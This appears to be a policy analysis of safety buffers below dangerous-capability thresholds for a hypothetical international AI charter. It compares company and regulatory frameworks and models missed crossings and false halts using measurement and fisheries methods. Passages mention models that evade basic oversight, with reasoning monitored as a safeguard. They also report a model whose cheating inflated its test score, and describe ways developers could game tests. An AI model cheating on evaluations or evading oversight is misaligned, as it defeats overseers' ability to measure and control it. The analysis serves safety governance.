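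A buffer defined this way can be better than a fixed one, because a fixed factor becomes too small if progress speeds up. The steeper trend that AISI found at larger token budgets would be a good reason to move an alert. But outsiders can check whether the buffer is adequate only if they know its width and the interval it has to cover. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, gives neither. It describes alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than critical levels. It calls for a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model, and another after changes that could undermine the earlier safety reasoning.

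Google DeepMind may also raise the alert threshold. It can do so when a model triggers the alert but the company judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from a critical level, so that the buffer "remains appropriate". Anthropic's 2023 policy had a similar provision for tests that proved too cautious, but it also stated a factor of six, which readers could compare the decision with.

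Google DeepMind accepts that other groups may put far more effort into eliciting dangerous abilities than its own testers do, so it wants cautious tests. But it doesn't expect anyone to work much harder than it does at using AI for AI research, so for that risk it may also judge a model by how much the model has sped up the company's own work. This reasoning is sound for a model that stays inside a leading company, but weaker for one that a defecting member state takes with it.

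In April 2026, version 3.1 also added Tracked Capability Levels for risks that are significant but not severe. The first, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, covers models that give people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of attacks on that scale. The second, for stealth and situational awareness, covers models that can understand their own setting and evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind can't rule out that they would significantly undermine human control.

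Google DeepMind requires safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk before it releases a model at the weapons level outside the company. To develop the model further, it only has to judge the security around the weights adequate. For a model at the stealth level, the company periodically assesses risk, including from high-risk internal uses. If it finds the remaining risk from internal use unacceptable, it adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. Models at critical levels must meet the heavier requirement of a safety case, a structured argument that the company has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level.

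Like warning thresholds, the tracked levels lie below the critical levels and call for lighter duties. They are not quite a buffer, because each marks a smaller harm in its own right. The stealth level is also not entirely new. The 2025 framework used almost the same words to define a critical level, the first of two for what Google DeepMind called deceptive alignment, and named automated monitoring as the safeguard. In 2026 Google DeepMind moved that description to the tracked category, where monitoring depends on the result of an assessment. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, describes the tracked levels as an improvement overall but criticises the framework's continued reliance on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

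### Margins in guidance and regulation

METR's 2024 example protocol for testing autonomous abilities recommends a safety margin to allow for improvements after a model has been tested. Judging by METR's experiment with GPT-4, a margin that is ample for a finished product could be far too small for an unfinished model.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) calls for a margin in more general terms. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one tier that their model has not reached. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that suits the risk. The margin has to allow for improvements in capability after the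 assessment, weaknesses in the assessment, such as under-elicitation, and the chance that safeguards fail or someone gets around them.

The code gives no figure for the margin, but it cites the elicitation gap as a reason to have one. Signatories that find a risk unacceptable must not continue development or release as planned until they have dealt with it, so the margin can in principle stop training. Anthropic's stated reason for its 2023 buffer was the delay between tests, and it handled elicitation separately.

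Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in 2025. The framework sets red lines, which are intolerable thresholds, and yellow lines below them, which are early-warning indicators. A model that has crossed neither is in a green zone, where routine deployment and monitoring are enough. The developer strengthens its safeguards and controls deployment when a model crosses a yellow line, and suspends development, deployment or both when it crosses a red line.

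Of the company and expert frameworks described here, the Chinese one comes closest to the imagined charter's warning design, but it does not set a standard distance between its yellow and red lines. A joint project that included China and European states could combine the Chinese framework's two lines with the European code's list of uncertainties without much conflict of principle, but its negotiators would still have to decide how far apart the lines should be.

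### A limit set low because nobody knows the danger line

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement on superintelligence would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP, and would require governments to monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It sets these limits low because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the draft's limit on training runs.

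The draft sets precise limits but has no measurable buffer, because the drafters don't claim to know how much compute is dangerous. An advantage of its approach is that measuring compute requires no elicitation, so a weak tester can't make a training run look smaller. But like any fixed compute limit, it loosens as algorithms improve. If they improved threefold a year, as in Anthropic's worked example, then after about two years a run of 10^24 FLOP would be equivalent to a run of 10^25 FLOP today. The draft's prohibition on some AI research would slow this loosening.

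The table separates the rules that state a size from those that state only an intention.

| Rule | Stated size | Stated intention | What the first trigger requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 6 times effective compute, with tests every 4 times | Prevent overshoot between tests | Next level's safeguards, or a pause in training |
| Anthropic, 2025 | None, apart from a checkpoint at 2 to 8 hour tasks | Show that the model is "sufficiently far below" each threshold | Stronger safeguards if the company can't show this; preparation and more tests at the checkpoint |
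| Anthropic, July 2026 | None | Earlier thresholds "may be sensible" | Nothing before the threshold itself |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 times effective compute or 3 months of fine-tuning, the same as the test interval | Give warning before a critical level | A response plan; a hold or extra procedures if safeguards aren't ready |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | None | Alert before the next tests; adjust if progress makes the buffer inadequate | Assessment and a response plan, which may include a hold |
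| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | None; alerts "marginally earlier" than critical levels | Same, plus Tracked Capability Levels for lesser harms | Assessment and a response plan; lighter safeguards at tracked levels |
| METR's example protocol, 2024 | No general figure | Allow for improvements after testing | Depends on the developer's own thresholds |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | None | Allow for later gains, under-elicitation and failed safeguards | Action before development or release continues, if the risk is unacceptable |
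| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, 2025 | No standard distance | Yellow lines warn before red lines | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Monitoring from 10^22 FLOP, prohibition above 10^24; distance to danger unknown | Stay well below an unknown danger line | Government monitoring |

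## How does the width of a buffer change missed crossings and false halts?

A wider buffer catches more dangerous models but also halts more harmless ones. The size of both effects depends on how widely test scores scatter around real capability. Drafters can calculate them with a simple error model, like those that measurement laboratories and fisheries scientists already use to set safety margins. All the inputs below for the imagined charter are illustrative, and the calculations take as given the miss rate that the states will tolerate.

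### A model of the error

The error model counts capability in doublings of time horizon, and the danger line stays at 160 hours. The elicitation gap makes a score too low, while noise, such as a lucky run or an unrepresentative choice of tasks, can push it either way. So

measured score = real capability − gap + noise

The last two terms combine into one error, the gap minus the noise, which is the number of doublings by which the score falls short. A negative error means that the score is too high. Suppose the error follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and spread, or standard deviation, s. About 68% of errors then lie within one spread of the mean and about 95% within two.

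Let b be the width of the buffer in doublings. A model exactly at the line escapes if its score falls short by more than b, which gives

P(miss at the line) = 1 − Φ((b − μ)/s)

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below a point z spreads above its centre. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(1.645) is 95%. The curve is symmetrical, so Φ(−1) is 16%.

A harmless model k doublings below the line would score k lower even with no error. It sets off the trigger if its score falls short by b − k or less, so

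P(false trigger, k below the line) = Φ((b − k − μ)/s)

This probability is the same in an early-halt design as in a warning design.

The worked case sets μ and s to 1, so a typical model's real horizon is twice its measured horizon, and the ratio g lies between 1 and 4 for about two-thirds of models. It sets k to 2, which gives the harmless model a real horizon of 40 hours. A spread of 1 could come from a gap that varies by 0.8 between models and independent noise of 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1². These values are plausible, but the evidence isn't enough to establish them. METR's strict interval for GPT-5.6 Sol, 5 to 40 hours, implies noise of nearly 0.8 doublings, and the gains from better elicitation of unchanged weights ranged from nothing to nearly three doublings.

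### What each width buys

With a buffer of two doublings, (b − μ)/s is 1, so the chance of a miss at the line is 1 − Φ(1), or 16%. For the 40-hour model, (b − k − μ)/s is −1, so the chance of a false halt is Φ(−1), also 16%. The same formulas give the other rows.

| Buffer (doublings) | Trigger at a measured | Missed crossing, model at the line | False trigger, model at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
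| 0 | 160 hours | 84% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 80 hours | 50% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 40 hours | 16% | 16% |
| 2.645 | 26 hours | 5% | 36% |

Without a buffer, about five in six models at the line pass unnoticed. A buffer of one doubling only cancels the average gap, so half are still missed. To hold misses to 5%, the buffer has to extend 1.645 spreads beyond the average gap, and more than a third of 40-hour models then set off the trigger. Widening the buffer from 2 doublings to 2.645, the last step in the table, cuts misses by 11 percentage points but raises false triggers by 20. A 1% miss rate would require a buffer of about 3.3 doublings, and 63% of 40-hour models would then set off the trigger.

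The miss rates are for a model exactly at the line, which is the hardest dangerous model to catch. With the two-doubling buffer, a model at 320 hours, one doubling past the line, is missed 2.3% of the time. The false trigger rate also depends on how capable the harmless model is. Under the 26-hour trigger, it is 0.9% for a 10-hour model and 74% for an 80-hour model, though many governments would regard a halt at 80 hours as a minor mistake.

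The rows also apply to a charter that warns at 40 hours and halts at 80. It would fail to halt half of the models at the line and fail to warn about 16% of them. The 40-hour model would cause a false halt 2.3% of the time and a false alarm 16% of the time.

### Guard bands in measurement

Inspectors who certify goods face the same choice, and they call the buffer a guard band. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from OIML, the intergovernmental body for measurements that laws and trade rely on, defines a guard band as the interval between the limit on an item's true value and the limit that inspectors apply to its measured value. In the charter, the danger line is the limit on the true value and the trigger is the limit on the measured value.

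The guide uses the same function. If an item must not exceed a limit T, and it measures y with uncertainty u, it conforms with probability Φ((T − y)/u). An item that measures exactly T therefore has a 50% chance of exceeding the limit. ISO 14253-1, an international standard for deciding whether products meet their specifications, sets a default guard band of 2u, which keeps that chance to at most 2.3% for accepted items. If the charter likewise allowed two spreads beyond the average gap, its buffer would be three doublings and its trigger 20 hours, and half of all 40-hour models would set it off.

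According to an OIML guide, a guard band reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In one of its examples, a factory makes resistors that must be within 0.2 ohms of 1,500 ohms, and 90 out of every 100 are. Inspectors use a meter with an uncertainty of 0.04 ohms and accept only resistors that measure within 0.18 ohms of the target. Out of every 100, they accept 84 on average, of which one is bad, and reject 16, of which seven are sound. Those seven are 44% of the rejected resistors but fewer than one in twelve of the sound ones.

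The same difference would appear under the charter. Suppose inspectors test 100 models, 10 of them at the danger line and 90 at 40 hours. With the 26-hour trigger, they would catch nine or ten dangerous models and stop about 33 harmless ones, so 77% of their halts would be false. With the 40-hour trigger, they would catch about eight dangerous models and stop 14 harmless ones, so 63% would be false. Most halts can therefore be mistakes even at a false-trigger rate of 16%, because most of the tested models are harmless.

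Factories can use what they know about how their products vary to set a guard band. In another of OIML's examples, a company makes ball bearings whose unwanted motion must stay under 2 micrometres. Measurements of a large sample indicate that about 4.2% of the bearings fail, and the company wants no more than 0.1% of those it ships to fail. It can reach this target by accepting only bearings that measure up to 1.7 micrometres, a guard band of only 1.3u, because few bearings lie near the limit. But it then rejects sound bearings amounting to about 7.5% of its output.

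A joint laboratory has no such record. It trains a few models, each more capable than the last, and if the project continues they will all approach the halt threshold. The drafters would do better to set the miss rate for a model at the threshold, which they can calculate without guessing how many models will be near it.

Some member states might want a guard band above the danger line instead, so that training stops only when the danger is almost certain. OIML calls this guarded rejection and illustrates it with speeding tickets. If the limit is 100 km/h and the radar has an uncertainty of 2%, police who want to be 99.9% sure should issue tickets only from about 107 km/h. Under the charter, inspectors who wanted to be 95% sure that a model had passed the danger line would have to wait for a measured horizon of 250 hours, if they had no other evidence about the model. With that trigger, 95%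 of models at the line would not be halted. The rule makes sense for traffic police because one missed speeder usually does little harm, but the charter exists to prevent an outcome much worse than a needless halt.

### What better elicitation changes

OIML's method assumes that the laboratory has already corrected its readings for every significant systematic error it knows of, meaning an error that pushes readings in a consistent direction. The average elicitation gap is an error of this kind. For a 5% miss rate, the charter's buffer therefore has two parts,

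b = μ + 1.645s

where μ corrects for the average gap and 1.645s is the guard band proper. If drafters always choose b in this way, the probability of a false trigger becomes

P(false trigger, k below the line) = Φ(1.645 − k/s)

and μ has dropped out. If every test understated capability by exactly one doubling, inspectors could simply double every measured horizon and there would be no errors at all. Needless halts come from not knowing which models have a large gap.

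Better elicitation usually helps because it reduces both the average gap μ and the spread s. When testers give every model a good scaffold and plenty of tokens, the tests miss a large share of capability in fewer models. Suppose μ and s both fall to 0.5. A 5% miss rate then needs a buffer of 1.32 doublings, which puts the trigger at 64 hours, and the 40-hour model sets it off 0.9% of the time instead of 36%. The drafters could also use some of the improvement to reduce misses. With a buffer of 1.5 doublings, missed crossings and false triggers would both be 2.3%, compared with 16% each for the two-doubling buffer under the original assumptions. But if testers halved the average gap and left the spread at 1, the false-trigger rate at a 5% miss rate would stay at 36%.

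Since the spread has two sources, inspectors can compare the benefits of spending on each. In the worked case, the gap varies by 0.8 and the noise by 0.6. If inspectors halve the noise, perhaps by buying many more tasks, s falls to 0.85 and false triggers fall from 36% to 24%. If they halve the variation in the gap, s falls to 0.72 and false triggers fall to 13%. So with these inputs, consistent elicitation reduces false triggers more than a larger test suite does.

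Better measurement also reduces both kinds of error in industry. For one production process without a guard band, OIML calculates that cutting measurement uncertainty to a fifth reduces the share of items that are bad but accepted from 0.1% to 0.04%, and the share that are good but rejected from 1.5% to 0.07%.

### When the inputs are wrong

A buffer designed to miss 5% of models can miss far more if the drafters underestimate the gap. If they choose 2.645 doublings because they think the average gap is 1, but it is really 2, the miss rate at the line is 26%. If the inspectors use a small token budget that hides 2.8 doublings on average, the size of the gain AISI found on its cyber tasks, the miss rate is 56%.

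The spread is also uncertain, and measurement laboratories have a standard way to allow for this. OIML describes a laboratory that screens animals for illegal use of the steroid nandrolone. The laboratory tested ten prepared samples to estimate how much its readings varied. Ten readings give only a rough estimate, so it multiplied that estimate by 1.83 instead of the 1.645 it would have used for a well-known spread. If the charter's inspectors had estimated s by retesting ten old models, and already knew μ, the same adjustment would widen the buffer to 2.83 doublings and raise false triggers to 43%. With fewer retests, the multiplier would be larger.

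The bell curve is also an assumption. It makes very large gaps rare, but a tester who overlooks something important, such as a tool the developer trained the model to use, can miss several doublings at once. Suppose nine tests in ten behave as in the worked case, and the tenth has a blind spot that raises the average gap to three doublings. The 2.645-doubling buffer would then miss 11% of models at the line. To get back to 5%, the drafters would have to widen the buffer to about 3.3 doublings. The trigger would then be at 17 hours, and 55% of 40-hour models would set it off. Searching for blind spots would probably burden the project less than a buffer wide enough to cover them.

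A test score can also be far too high. If GPT-5.6 Sol's real horizon was 11.3 hours, counting its cheats as successes would have made its score about 4.6 doublings too high. In the worked case, an error that large should almost never happen.

### Growth between tests

These probabilities describe the moment of a test, but the buffer also has to cover growth until the next one, as Anthropic's did in 2023. If capability grows by d doublings between tests, the last test before the crossing may find the model d below the line. To catch it 95% of the time at that test, the charter needs

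b = d + μ + 1.645s

With one doubling of growth between tests, the buffer widens from 2.645 doublings to 3.645, and the trigger drops to about 13 hours. The probability that the 40-hour model sets it off rises from 36% to 74%. If growth is one doubling every four months, these figures apply to testing every four months. Monthly tests would add only a quarter of a doubling to the buffer, and the false-trigger rate would be 46%. Faster growth within a training run would mean more growth between tests at the same interval, so inspectors should probably schedule tests by training progress and not by the calendar alone.

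A buffer's effect can also be measured by how much earlier it stops a project. With the 5% buffer and no allowance for growth, a model's score reaches the trigger, on average, when its real capability is b − μ below the line. That is 1.645 doublings below, at a real horizon of about 51 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, an early-halt design would stop the project about 6.6 months before it reached the danger line. Allowing for one doubling of growth adds four months, for a total of 10.6. With the better elicitation described above and no allowance for growth, the project would stop 3.3 months early.

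The times vary widely around the average. If the same error persists throughout a project, one project in twenty would trigger the halt only after passing the line, and another one in twenty more than 13 months too early. These times shrink in proportion if capability doubles faster. If it doubled every two months, the average would fall from 6.6 months to 3.3, and the states would have half as long to prepare their safeguards.

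### Repeated tests and shared errors

More frequent tests reduce the growth that the buffer has to cover, but each one is another chance of a false trigger. Suppose inspectors test ten times while the project's models are at 40 hours, and use the two-doubling buffer, so that each test has a 16% chance of a false trigger. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false trigger is

1 − 0.84^10 = 82%

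The errors are probably not independent across tests. The noise may differ each time if the inspectors use new tasks, but the same team with the same scaffold will tend to leave a similar gap at every test. If all ten tests share the whole error, their scores are identical and the chance of a false trigger stays at 16%. If they share half of the error variance, the chance is about 54%.

Shared errors also reduce the protection that repeated tests give. For a model at the danger line, the chance that ten tests all miss it is practically zero if their errors are independent, about 0.5% if half the error variance is shared, and 16% if all of it is. An inspection team gains nothing by repeating a poor test ten times, but a second team with its own scaffolds and prompts might help. The charter could reduce the shared error by rotating teams among the member states, although every team would share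 any weakness in the best methods known at the time.

One way to reduce false halts is to halt only if a second test confirms the first. If the tests' errors are independent, this rule cuts the chance of a false halt from 16% to 2.5%, but it raises the chance of missing a model at the line from 16% to 29%, because a miss on either test now prevents a halt. If the two tests share the whole error, the second test changes neither rate.

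### Precautionary limits in fisheries

Fisheries managers have used such buffers in international agreements for decades. The Centre for International Law's *1995 Fish Stocks Agreement* (2019), an unofficial text of the UN treaty, has an annex of guidelines on precautionary reference points for stocks that migrate over long distances or straddle national waters and the high seas. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Reference Points & Rules*, international fisheries agreements require the risk of exceeding a limit to be "very low". Scientists still have to decide what numerical probability counts as "very low".

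The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) advises governments on how much fish to catch in the north-east Atlantic. Its *Advice on fishing opportunities* (2022) defines a limit called Blim, the weight of spawning fish below which there is a high risk that too few young fish will join the stock. A higher level, Bpa, adds a safety margin for uncertainty in the stock estimate. For long-lived, well-studied stocks, ICES aims for at least a 95% probability of staying above Blim.

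Magnusson, in the manual for a software package that implements these rules, gives the formula for the margin and attributes it to ICES's 2017 technical guidelines:

Bpa = Blim × exp(1.645σ)

Here σ is the standard error of the logarithm of the estimated spawning stock. If the true stock is exactly at Blim, the logarithm of the estimate varies around log Blim with standard deviation σ. The estimate exceeds Bpa only if its logarithm is more than 1.645σ too high, which has a probability of 1 − Φ(1.645), or 5%. In the charter's notation this is b = μ + 1.645s with μ = 0, except that the buffer lies above the limit because the danger in fisheries is a stock that is too low.

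The package manual's example, from ICES, has a Blim of 100 and a σ of 0.15, which gives a Bpa of about 128, a margin of 28%. The spread in the charter's worked case is one doubling, or 0.69 in natural logarithms. That is more than four times the spread in the fisheries example, so the same formula gives a factor of 3.1. The average gap then doubles this to 6.3, the factor between 160 hours and 26. The charter's buffer is wide because AI tests, under these assumptions, are far less precise than a good stock assessment.

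Fisheries scientists also allow for errors that persist. A 2022 workshop report by ICES describes simulations that test its reference points over 200 years of fishing. By default, the simulations use an assessment error of 0.212 and a correlation of 0.423 between the errors of one year and the next, so scientists who overestimate a stock one year will probably overestimate it the next. ICES can support these figures by comparing each year's estimate with later estimates for that year. The equivalent for a charter would be to retest old AI models with newer methods.

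Under the fisheries rule for long-lived stocks, ICES advises a normal rate of fishing when the stock is above a trigger level. Below the trigger, the advised rate falls in proportion to the size of the stock. The trigger equals Bpa for a large majority of stocks, according to the workshop report. With a trigger of 128, an estimated stock of 115 would lead to a rate about 10% below normal. ICES advises no catch only if the stock would not recover above Blim within the forecast year even without fishing, or if the forecast is too sensitive to its assumptions. A false trigger near the top of the buffer therefore reduces fishing only slightly, which makes a wide buffer easier to accept than it would be under the charter's early halt.

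Experts apply the rules unevenly even when the formula is simple. The ICES workshop called the guidelines complex and "not always well understood or followed" by the people who assess stocks. A later meeting, the *Workshop on the calculation and evaluation of new reference point*, was asked to propose alternative definitions and methods. If 26 hours were written into a charter, it would be hard to revise in this way. It might work better for the charter to specify the tolerated miss rate and let a technical body recalculate the trigger as its estimates of μ and s improve.

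A buffer's effect also depends on whether governments follow the scientific advice. Norway's Institute of Marine Research (2025) reports that the stock of Northeast Arctic cod has fallen below Bpa after a long period in which too few young fish joined it. Managers nevertheless set the 2025 quotas for cod and haddock above the advice. The institute warns that continuing to fish above the advice would increase the risk of the cod falling below Blim.

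## What should happen when a model crosses the warning threshold?

A halt to training can't be partial, whereas fisheries managers can cut a catch by a tenth. Drafters who want a milder response at the warning threshold can choose a deadline for deeper tests, a cap on further scaling, stronger security and safeguards, or notice to the member states. Any response imposes some burden when the alarm is false, and most alarms probably will be. In the earlier example of 100 tested models, only 37% of those that set off the 40-hour trigger were at the danger line. For the 26-hour trigger, the share was 23%.

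Let q be the share of alarms that are true, C the cost of the response, and V the value of the harm it averts when the alarm is true. The response is worthwhile if

q × V > C

So a response at the 40-hour trigger has to avert harm worth about 2.7 times its cost, and one at the 26-hour trigger about 4.4 times. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Holden Karnofsky (2024) applies a similar test to "tripwires", his term for capabilities that should set off costly precautions. The precautions should prevent more expected damage than they cost, including the cost of delaying useful AI. He looks for threats with a real chance of doing more than $100 billion in damage.

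Suppose a halt costs the project $2 billion (an invented figure). With $100 billion at stake, halting at the 40-hour trigger is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by at least 5.4 percentage points when the model really is at the line. A $20 million round of tests needs to cut it by only 0.054 points.

### What each response costs and gains

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Gain from a true alarm | Main weakness |
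|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate halt | Idle staff and chips, and lost ground to outside projects, until the states agree to resume | Capability stops growing, even if nobody ever confirms the danger | Weights that already exist can still be stolen |
| Deadline for deeper tests | Testers' time, tokens and access to the model | The states learn whether the danger is real | Training continues in the meantime |
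| Cap on further scaling | A smaller or later training step | The model can't get far past the warning during the tests | Better scaffolds and larger token budgets can still raise capability |
| Stronger security and safeguards | Money spent early, and slower daily work | Thieves and users get less out of a model that is already dangerous | They take a long time to build |
| Notice to the member states | Little money, but a risk of leaks and of states learning to ignore alarms | Governments can prepare, and can question the laboratory's account | Notice alone changes nothing in the laboratory |

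An immediate halt has the great advantage of working without any further decision, but it only prevents growth. If the model that measured 60 hours can really manage 180, a halt leaves dangerous weights on the laboratory's computers. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, gives an example commitment for this case, under which a developer that can't keep terrorists from stealing a model with the tripwire capability should not deploy or even store it.

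Deeper tests are attractive because developers can carefully measure the few suspicious models instead of guessing about every model. Karnofsky would pair cheap early tests with "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run within a year or so. In one, the model would guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. The cheap tests should measure prerequisite skills, so that a model that fails them would almost certainly fail the limit eval too. A model that passes the limit eval might still be harmless, but no practical test could show that, so he thinks developers should arguably assume a strong possibility that it has the dangerous capability. The charter could use this rule to decide when to end the deeper tests.

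A cap on scaling works while the tests are running, and inspectors can check it by counting computation, without eliciting the model's capabilities. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the leading ones, bases its cap on a "pre-scaleup safety case", a written argument that the next round of training won't take the model past a hazardous threshold without the right safeguards. A third party has to approve the safety case, and the developer must stop training at the limit it sets.

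The charter's drafters could use figures from earlier sections to set a cap. If effective compute grows ninefold a year and time horizons double every four months, each doubling of the horizon takes about 2.1 times the effective compute. A cap of 1.5 times the effective compute would allow about half a doubling. But this relationship comes from successive models and might not hold within one training run.

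A cap also has to allow for unexpected growth. METR measured a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and projected a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, within the following six months. That rise is 2.3 doublings, more than the imagined charter's whole buffer. The projection allowed for measurement error and for stronger models OpenAI might already have had in-house, but assumed no break in the trend.

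Security is the response most worth starting early, because a false alarm only brings forward spending that the laboratory would need to make anyway if its models kept improving. According to Karnofsky, strong security for model weights could take a lot of advance planning. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, a 2026 post, he recalls that one original purpose of company policies on dangerous capabilities was to make developers hurry to put safeguards in place. Under METR's template, a developer must stop frontier development if it can't confirm within four weeks of starting the deeper tests that its security matches the model's capabilities.

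Notifying people takes little effort and makes it harder for a developer to hide a bad result. Under METR's template, when a model reaches a low "pre-hazard" threshold on inexpensive benchmarks, the developer notifies its chief executive, its outside auditor and the whole organisation. It then begins the full evaluation process but doesn't stop training. METR leaves the threshold scores blank for each developer to fill in, and recommends setting them well below the results of human experts and reference models.

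### A full halt or graded duties?

Supporters of a halt at the lower line distrust the process that would follow a warning, because a laboratory could dispute the test, ask for another, and keep training while the member states argue. If the horizon doubles every four months, a six-month delay uses up one and a half doublings of a two-doubling buffer. Good tests also take time. The biology trial with 153 participants ran for eight weeks, or nearly half a doubling, before anyone could analyse the results.

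Any early-warning scheme depends on there being enough training between the warning sign and the dangerous capability for testers to catch the sign and stop. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that nobody can currently predict the size of this gap, or even show that it exists, because the sign and the capability might emerge together. They would halt development if tests reveal unacceptable danger, or if the developer can't justify the assumptions behind reassuring results, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate.

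People may also get used to each line as they reach it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, imagines a commitment written in 2020 to pause development if an AI showed deceptive behaviour, broke out of containment in a toy example or acted with some degree of agency. It argues that models have since crossed such lines and that developers should act as if they had made the commitment. This is limited evidence that people get used to lines, because no developer had adopted these ones and some may have been in the wrong place. But the member states would probably also be tempted to reinterpret a warning once it arrived.

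Graded duties allow a much earlier warning because the first response is less burdensome than a halt. Suppose that the routine test has the errors of the worked case, with an average gap of one doubling and a spread of one doubling, and that a deeper test halves both. The charter could warn at a measured 16 hours and halt only if the deeper test gave 62 hours or more. This would halt about 95% of models at the danger line, as would halting at 26 hours on the routine test alone, but it would cut false halts of 40-hour models from 36% to about 1%. Inspectors would have to run the deeper test on 63% of those 40-hour models.

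Nearly all of this benefit depends on the deeper test being better than the routine one. If it were only another routine test with independent errors, false halts would fall to about 23% at the same level of protection. A weakness in the best known methods would affect both tests, and the calculation ignores any training between them.

Experts surveyed in autumn 2024 supported extra safeguards and notification more strongly than a pause when a model exceeds a capability threshold. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 166 people in government, business, universities and civil society, on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). Extra safeguards had the highest average, at 1.23, followed by notifying the company's board (1.20), an independent public body (1.16) and the government (1.04). A pause when the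 company can't provide adequate safeguards averaged 0.83.

The more general statement that capability thresholds should help decide whether to pause development averaged only 0.50, and only one of the survey's 98 statements had a wider spread of answers. Support for a pause was much stronger, averaging 1.27, for "red lines", which Schuett and colleagues defined as capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards. In the charter's terms, these results fit a warning followed by a halt better than a halt at the warning. However, the survey asked about companies, not a joint project, and its capability thresholds marked the point where safeguards become necessary, not a buffer below it.

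The two positions are closer than they seem, because graded duties can lead to an automatic halt if they are not met in time. The charter could require notice and a cap on scaling immediately, then allow four weeks for the deeper tests and the security upgrade. If either was unfinished by then, or the tests found danger, training would stop automatically. The laboratory would gain nothing by stalling, since it would have to finish the tests to continue. After a halt, the states would have to agree to resume training, whereas under an open-ended warning they would have to agree to stop it. However, a state that wanted the project to fail could slow the tests down. The drafters could reduce that risk by appointing a second testing team in advance to take over if the first is late.

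### The incentive to test weakly

With a fixed buffer, a laboratory gains by testing badly. On the doublings scale, a model's real capability when the trigger goes off is

danger line − buffer + elicitation gap

Each time the gap between the measured and real horizons doubles, the laboratory can train through another doubling of the real horizon, which takes about four months at the assumed rate. If the gap were as large as the sevenfold difference that AISI found between token budgets, a 40-hour trigger would not go off until the real horizon was 280 hours. The laboratory can widen the gap without falsifying anything, just by choosing a modest budget, an old scaffold and a short testing period, all of which also save money.

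The more severe the required response, the stronger a developer's incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, report that Anthropic gave this as one reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026, since reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) similarly states as a formal proposition that when scores affect regulation, firms have an incentive to influence the design of the tests, and that this incentive increases with the stakes and with how easily private parties can shape the tests.

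This is a further argument against a full halt at the warning threshold, since milder duties give a laboratory less to avoid. In a joint project, a member state with a strong programme of its own might instead want the joint laboratory to stop, and could press for inspectors to count cheating as success.

### Remedies for weak testing

The charter could make the buffer depend on how good the tests are. The earlier formula, which sets the buffer at the average gap plus 1.645 times the spread, already does this if the drafters calculate both figures for the tests the laboratory actually runs. A larger average gap then widens the buffer by the same amount, so the laboratory gains nothing from weak testing. More consistent tests narrow the buffer. Cutting the spread from one doubling to half a doubling allows about 3.3 more months of training before the trigger goes off.

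A laboratory could qualify for the narrow buffer with a good demonstration and then test carelessly. If it used the 1.32-doubling buffer meant for good tests but its tests had the original errors, the miss rate at the danger line would be 37% instead of 5%. The laboratory would therefore have to show that its tests are good on the model under inspection. It could show that its scaffold beats the best public one, that its score has stopped rising with more tokens, and that its methods recover abilities hidden in password-locked copies of that model. Password tests can't reveal gains from future tools, so the buffer should never be reduced to zero, even after the best demonstration.

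Outside testers remove the most obvious conflict of interest. Schuett and colleagues' respondents agreed more strongly with external verification of thresholds than with any other statement (1.56). They preferred accredited third parties as verifiers (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79). But outside testers often depend on the developer for information. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify this, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. Inspectors under a charter would need access to the weights and the laboratory's internal tools, and the right to publish without its consent.

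Access to fixed weights also prevents a laboratory from avoiding a warning by switching between versions of a model at random. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), a theoretical paper on rules that rely on test results, warns that providers can game some requirements by randomising, including requirements about the worst result across several groups. A charter with separate thresholds for hacking and biology could have the same weakness. Suppose a warning applies to any model that solves at least half the tasks in either subject. One version solves 60% of the hacking tasks and 20% of the biology tasks, and another does the reverse. If the laboratory answered each question with a version chosen at random, it would score about 40% in both subjects and trigger no warning.

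When no better measure is available, the paper suggests a conservative rule that also covers such mixtures. In this example, the warning would apply whenever the two success rates added up to 50% or more. That would catch such a mixture, but also a model that scored 30% in each subject without mixing. Testing one fixed set of weights avoids this problem.

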